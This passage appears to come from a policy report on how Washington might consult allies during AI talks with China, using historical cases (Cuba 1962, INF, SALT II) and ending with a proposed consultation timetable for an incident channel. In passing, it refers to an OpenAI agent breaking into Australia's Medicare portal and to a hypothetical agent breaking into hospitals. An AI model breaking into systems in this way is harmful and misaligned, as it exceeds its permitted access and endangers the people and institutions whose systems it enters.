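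The British bombs were one reason for the change. Another was the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, which alarmed Washington and made it keener to pool scientific work with its allies. But the wording of the amendment shows that Congress made an ally's own progress a condition for sharing. The earlier restriction had not stopped Britain from getting the bomb, but it had made Britain spend years repeating work that Americans had already done.

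This could encourage European governments that want their own frontier models, but they have less time than Britain had. A bomb design from 1946 was still useful in 1958, while knowledge of a frontier model may be out of date within months. An ally that spent 12 years building an equivalent would miss early information about many generations of models. A testing institute is quicker and far cheaper to build than a frontier model, and it gives an ally something to offer, since American developers want their safeguards tested. Unlike the British bomb, though, an institute depends on continued access, and it can do little to judge the newest models if a developer or the US government withdraws that access.

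## Consulting allies before, during and after talks with a rival

American allies need to follow Washington's negotiations with China as well as American AI models, because both can affect their safety. Consulting an ally means asking for its view while a decision can still change, but diplomats often also use "consultation" for informing an ally of a decision already made.

### What allies fear from a deal made without them

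An ally may fear that its protector will trade away its security. Japan's relations with China had been poor since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, her government feared that Trump would make concessions to him at Japan's expense, according to Fakti's *Takaichi, Trump Coordinate Positions on China*. An AI agreement could harm Japan's security without mentioning Japan. A ban on drones that choose their own targets, for example, might weaken American plans to defend Taiwan.

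A deal can also bind allies that never agreed to it. If the United States and China capped training runs, the cap might cover American companies' data centres in Britain or Japan, and the host governments would then have to admit Chinese inspectors.

Allies may also worry that a deal will stop the stronger partner from sharing technology. Harold (2025) explains in *Working with Japan and Korea to Compete with China on AI* that the United States signed agreements with Japan and South Korea in October 2025 to cooperate on AI and outcompete China. If the United States later promised China to keep dangerous models from spreading, Japan and South Korea would want to know whether they could still use those models.

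### What to tell allies, and when

| Stage | Main choice | Reason to tell more | Reason to tell less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the talks | Inform allies of the position, or ask for their views first | They can still change it | A leak would show the rival where the allies disagree |
| During the talks | Reveal only the current offer, or also the least the government would accept | Allies can prepare for the likely result | A rival that learns the minimum will offer no more |
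| Before signing | Show allies the text, or only describe it | An ally may spot a clause that binds it | A late objection could wreck the deal |
| After signing | Share only the published text, or also any private understandings | Allies can plan around the real terms | The rival may have insisted on secrecy |

Thomas Kennedy, a US Army colonel who studied NATO consultation, recommended that the US government find more consistent ways to consider allies' views while it was still forming a policy. This is harder than briefing allies later, because US agencies may not yet agree with each other.

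Negotiators can ask each ally which terms it could not accept without revealing their own minimum terms. An offer is less sensitive than a minimum, since the rival will soon receive the offer anyway. Officials can also brief allies orally and take their papers with them when they leave.

Deciding which allies to tell first is awkward. The European Leadership Network's *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (2019) recommends that NATO consult all its members equally and that the United States "lead but listen". Equal treatment avoids resentment, but it means more people know the secret. One compromise is to brief every ally on the same day and give more detail to those the agreement affects most.

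### Seven hours' notice in October 1962

President Kennedy had already decided to blockade Cuba when he sent Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, to tell President Charles de Gaulle about the Soviet missiles there. Acheson reached de Gaulle's office at about 5 p.m. on 22 October, seven hours before Kennedy's speech announcing the blockade. He brought a letter and part of the speech, and a CIA officer showed de Gaulle aerial photographs of the missile sites.

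De Gaulle called this "a notification and not a consultation", according to the French record in Wilson Center's *Meeting between General Charles de Gaulle and Dean Acheson, Elysee Palace, Paris* (1962). But he said France could not object, because a country under threat may defend itself. Only the French, British and West German governments received such notice.

The other NATO allies learned of the blockade at a council meeting at 10 p.m., two hours before the speech. Acheson read out a prepared text, according to the CIA officer's account in the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14*. The instructions allowed no photographs, so the officer passed round only a map from which he had cut the code words. The Belgian representative had heard on the radio that NATO's American commander had put the alliance's forces on alert without asking the council, and he and the Dutch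 representative complained. An American general then read out the real order, which only urged commanders to be more vigilant, and both men withdrew their remarks. The council might have avoided the quarrel if the Americans had explained the order at the start.

American officials kept the secret until Kennedy spoke, but by the night of 23 October the British press had all the photographs. The Americans also authorised a briefing for French journalists. The embassy's second-in-command worried about how de Gaulle would react to reading in the newspapers what Acheson had told him in strict secrecy.

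Acheson flew on to Bonn and met the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, on 23 October. The State Department's *Telegram 1205 from Bonn, October 24* records that Adenauer supported Kennedy but thought the blockade would not be enough. By January 1963 he was complaining to de Gaulle that the Americans had noticed the danger too late and had failed to get inspections in Cuba, according to a Wilson Center introduction to German documents.

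On 28 October, the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk about a Soviet message that linked the Cuban missiles to American ones in Turkey. Rusk assured him that Washington had made no commitments to Moscow beyond Cuba (State Department's *Memorandum of conversation between Rusk and Alphand, October 28*). But Rusk knew that the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, had privately told the Soviet ambassador the evening before that the United States would remove the missiles from Turkey within a few months. Keeping this secret made it easier to end the crisis, but it meant that an ally got a false answer to a direct question about a deal that affected NATO.

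Seven hours' notice was defensible in a crisis that had begun a week earlier, especially since the allies agreed with the aim. Talks on AI last for months, so a government cannot use lack of time to justify giving its allies equally short notice.

### NATO's standing groups

NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. West Germany and other allies without nuclear weapons wanted a say in American plans that could lead to nuclear explosions on their soil. The group let their defence ministers discuss when the alliance might use nuclear weapons, though the American president kept the final decision. It also replaced a proposed NATO nuclear fleet. Moscow had opposed the fleet in the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so consulting the allies through the group instead helped Washington reach an agreement with its rival.

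In the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most Western European capitals. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned in 1977 that the planned SALT II treaty would make the superpowers equal in long-range weapons while Moscow kept its growing advantage in Europe. That October, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group set up a High Level Group, which the National Security Archive describes as a key moment on the way to the alliance's response.

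In December 1979, NATO decided to deploy American missiles with 572 warheads in five European countries unless negotiations removed the need for them. Its new Special Consultative Group tracked those negotiations. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) reports that Washington was largely undecided at first about what to propose and formed its views partly through consultation. NATO agreed in advance that only the superpowers would negotiate, that both would accept equal limits on their missiles, and that each must be able to check the other's compliance. Ralph Dietl's history *Beyond Parity* also dates the allies' influence on American arms control to the Carter years.

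The consultations changed the American position at least once. When the talks began in November 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the deployment only if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this kind. As the talks stalled and protests grew, European governments pressed for a more flexible offer. In early 1983, after consulting them, the United States proposed an equal limit of no more than 450 warheads for each side. The Soviet Union refused, but European leaders could tell voters that the United States had tried, and the American missiles began to arrive late that year.

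The consultative group sometimes got little notice of new US positions. In February 1986, Canadian diplomats noted that Washington shared them with the group right before presenting them to the Soviet side (Wilson Center's *Washington, DC to Department of External Affairs (Canada), 'Alliance Problems Over INF'* (1986)). In a second cable, Canadian diplomats adapted Churchill's remark about democracy, calling collective consultation on nuclear weapons the worst form except for all the others (Wilson Center's *Brussels–NATO (BNATO) to Department of External Affairs (Canada), 'Alliance Problems Over INF'* (1986)).

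In December 1985, the NATO allies endorsed a new proposal about a month before Soviet negotiators were to receive it. The American official Allen Holmes refused to give journalists the details, but a senior American official later told them which missiles Washington was willing to exchange (Los Angeles Times' *NATO Allies Endorse U.S. Plan for Limits on Missiles in Europe*). So a government that worries about leaks from its allies also has to control its own officials.

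The consultative group could not fully protect allies from limits on their own weapons. Moscow dropped its demand to count British and French nuclear forces in 1985, but two years later it demanded that West Germany give up its 72 Pershing IA missile launchers. Washington replied that a treaty between the superpowers could not cover German missiles. Chancellor Helmut Kohl still announced under Soviet pressure in August 1987 that he would scrap them, because West Germany would otherwise have been the only NATO country left with missiles of that range.

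Bohlen and colleagues, some of whom worked on these negotiations, believe the talks could not have succeeded without the consultations. The allies also had unusual leverage, because Washington needed their permission to deploy the missiles. Most American allies have no such leverage over AI talks, though the Netherlands has some through ASML, which makes chipmaking machines.

### The alarm after Reykjavik

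Despite years of consultation, Reagan shocked America's allies when he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed abolishing all ballistic missiles within ten years, and even all nuclear weapons, in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They reached no agreement because Gorbachev insisted on confining American research on missile defence to laboratories.

European governments had not expected such a sweeping proposal. They relied on American nuclear weapons to deter larger Soviet conventional forces, and Britain was buying American Trident missiles that the proposal would have abolished. Secretary of State George Shultz went straight to Brussels to brief NATO ministers, but he could only explain what had already happened.

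Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher flew to Camp David in November, where she and Reagan issued a statement giving priority to limits on intermediate-range missiles, a 50 per cent cut in long-range weapons and a ban on chemical weapons. It reaffirmed NATO's nuclear deterrence, and Reagan confirmed his support for the Trident sale. Europeans were still worried in December 1987, when the allies endorsed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. NATO's secretary general, Lord Carrington, warned against further talks that might lead to "the denuclearization of Europe", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Urge Quick Senate Approval of Arms Pact*.

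Consulting allies on a prepared position does little to protect them if the leader improvises during the talks. Allies can reduce this risk by asking beforehand which subjects the leader will not discuss, and by arranging to meet soon after the talks, before an improvised idea becomes policy.

### Japan and the missiles in Asia

The SS-20 could also hit Japan, which did not belong to NATO or its consultative group. Several proposals would have made Europe safer but left Japan under threat. In 1982, the American negotiator Paul Nitze privately suggested a compromise that would have allowed 90 SS-20s in Asia. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered to remove the missiles from Europe but keep a smaller force in Asia.

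Japanese officials objected that Europeans would gain while Japan remained in danger. Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone had made the same case at the 1983 summit in Williamsburg, where the G7 leaders declared that their countries' security was indivisible and needed a global approach. In July 1987, Gorbachev told an Indonesian journalist that he was willing to give up the missiles worldwide.

Japan's pressure probably helped, but Washington had its own reasons to want a worldwide ban. The missiles were mobile, so Moscow could have moved those in Asia back towards Europe, and it is easier to check that a country has none of a weapon than that it has 100. Because the United States already preferred a worldwide ban, this case is weaker evidence of an ally's influence than the change of 1983, when European governments persuaded Reagan to offer something he liked less.

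### The SALT II clause on circumvention

In the SALT II treaty of 1979, each side agreed not to circumvent the limits through another state or in any other way. The superpowers' 1975 draft already had a similar article, and its list of contents includes a separate article that apparently concerned transfers (Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975)). Moscow wanted to ban transfers of the limited weapons to allies, but Washington refused, and the final treaty had a clause on circumvention but none on transfers.

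According to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II*, European governments still feared that the clause would stop the United States from giving them cruise missile technology, and their concerns became public at a NATO meeting in December 1977. The British, French and West German leaders later backed the treaty in public despite their doubts, so an ally's public support is poor evidence that it is satisfied.

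In June 1979, the United States told the NATO council that the non-circumvention clause in the SALT II treaty added no new obligation, would not disturb existing cooperation with allies, and left the United States free to consider transfers to them case by case. That October, the minister Lord Trefgarne told the House of Lords that the British government was satisfied that the country's interests were safe (Hansard (1979)). In July 1980, the United States agreed to sell Britain Trident missiles.

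The sale was a good sign for Britain but not a full test, because the treaty never entered into force. Moscow had not signed the American statement to NATO and could have disputed it. An ally is safer if both rivals accept the exception in the treaty's text.

### What allies heard about the AI talks in 2026

Japan's contacts with Washington are the best documented. Yeni Şafak's *Japan PM Takaichi to meet Trump Tuesday ahead of US-China summit* reports that Trump phoned Takaichi after his May 2026 visit to Beijing and briefed her on his talks with Xi. On 20 September, Bessent told reporters that he had proposed an AI notification system to China. Takaichi met Trump in New York two days later, so her government could have read about the proposal in the press before the meeting.

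Takaichi had moved her trip to the United Nations forward by two days to see Trump before Xi did. They talked for about half an hour and agreed to coordinate closely on China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Japan's Takaichi discuss China in meeting ahead of Xi's US trip*. The Japanese spokesman mentioned AI as a field where the two allies wanted to win a technological competition. His published remarks do not mention the AI talks with China, but Trump may still have told her about them, since governments often leave such briefings out of their accounts. After the summit, Japan's chief cabinet secretary declined to comment on contacts between other countries.

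Trump spent two days in Manila before going to Shenzhen. On 17 November he met the leaders of Japan, India and Australia, the other members of the Quad. He told reporters that he wanted AI to be "dominated by nations that share our values", and the four countries reaffirmed a joint scheme to fund AI development (Interaksyon's *Trump meets key US regional allies in Manila ahead of China visit* (2026)). The Business Times' *Trump meets regional allies in Manila ahead of China visit* reports that they are also spending more than $85 million to widen access to trusted AI systems in the region. Analysts quoted in Arab News' *Trump seeks diplomatic gains on Asia tour as Putin arrives in China* thought the meeting was too short for much beyond pleasantries.

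Takaichi also spoke briefly with Trump at a dinner that evening. Japan's Foreign Ministry reported only that they would keep cooperating on the Indo-Pacific and other matters. The coming summit with Xi and Putin had drawn comparisons with Yalta, where the American, British and Soviet leaders shaped the post-war order in 1945 (The Straits Times' *Japan PM Sanae Takaichi speaks with Trump ahead of high-stakes three-way meet*). The next day, President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines was expected to ask for clearer assurances that the United States would defend Philippine ships in the South China Sea. When a reporter asked about tensions there, Trump said, "I'm not concerned at all" (Interaksyon's *Trump lauds defense alliance with Philippines ahead of China talks* (2026)).

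The meetings in Manila took place before Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, so allies could not learn the result there. Allies also had no text to study afterwards, because no written statement from Shenzhen included the understanding on military AI that Bessent described on television (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). When Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, he also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad (KJZZ). That restriction could affect allies hoping to host such centres sooner than any guardrail would.

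These public contacts do not show what Washington told South Korea, Britain, the European Union, NATO and Taiwan about the AI talks. It may have briefed them through embassies, intelligence services or NATO's headquarters. The contacts also do not show what Washington told Australia in private. Australia has a particular interest in the incident channel because an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal.

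China's partners could read Beijing's published list of results from September. At a summit with Southeast Asian leaders on 16 November, Premier Li Qiang called on them to "stand united" and praised their trade with China, but the reports of his speech do not mention the AI talks. Beijing may have told Moscow and others more in private.

### A consultation plan for the incident channel

Suppose Washington and Beijing begin detailed talks on how to run their incident channel. The American side could consult its allies on this timetable:

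| Time | Allies | What Washington tells them | What it asks or holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks before the talks | Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, the EU and NATO, all in the same week; Taiwan separately | The aim of the channel, and that it will not discuss Taiwan or access to models there | Asks what each could not accept |
| Three weeks before | Technical experts from the same allies | The proposed threshold for a warning and the message format | Asks for objections within a week; keeps its minimum terms secret |
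| During the talks | The same allies, after each round | What each side proposed, in an oral briefing | Holds back names and technical details that an attacker could use |
| One week before signing | The same allies | The full text, including any private understandings | Asks whether any clause binds them or exposes their secrets |
| Within two days of signing | All allies and partners | The published text and a list of contacts | Invites questions |
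| Every six months | All allies and partners | The number of warnings and how quickly each side answered | Holds back the victims' identities unless they agree |

Washington would brief Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan, which handles relations with the island in place of an embassy. In 1982 the Reagan administration assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales. Washington could give Taiwan a similar assurance about its AI talks with Beijing.

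The text should also contain the kind of exception SALT II lacked. It might read, "Nothing in this agreement limits the exchange of information, technology or assistance between either party and other states." Beijing could probably accept this, since it has its own partners and the agreement concerns only warnings.

Allies would also need a promise that Washington will warn them of an incident in their own networks at least as quickly as it would warn Beijing of one in China's. Without it, if an American agent broke into hospitals in both Osaka and Chengdu, China might get an urgent message and Japan, if the Medicare case is a guide, an email to a public inbox. If the message to Beijing contained information from Japanese investigators, Washington would first need Tokyo's consent to send it. Washington and Tokyo should agree in advance on what either may pass on at once, because having to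 find a Japanese minister at 3 a.m. could delay the warning by hours.
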